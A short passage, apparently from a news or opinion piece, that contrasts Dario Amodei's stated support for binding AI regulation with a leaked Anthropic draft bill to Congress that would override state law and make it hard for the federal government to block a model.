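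The last test is whether the company supports binding rules that would also restrain it. On paper, Anthropic does. Amodei wants regulators to be able to block his company's training runs, and he would legally require a wait at least four times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted. But earlier in the autumn somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. According to Calvin, the bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a model. Mowshowitz thought it wasn't clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei, by contrast, says in his essay that federal law should mainly set minimum standards that states are free to exceed in most areas.

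The essay and the draft bill can't both describe what Anthropic wants. In January, when the new Congress meets and the company decides whether to start training its next model, Anthropic's lobbyists will have to say which version they support.
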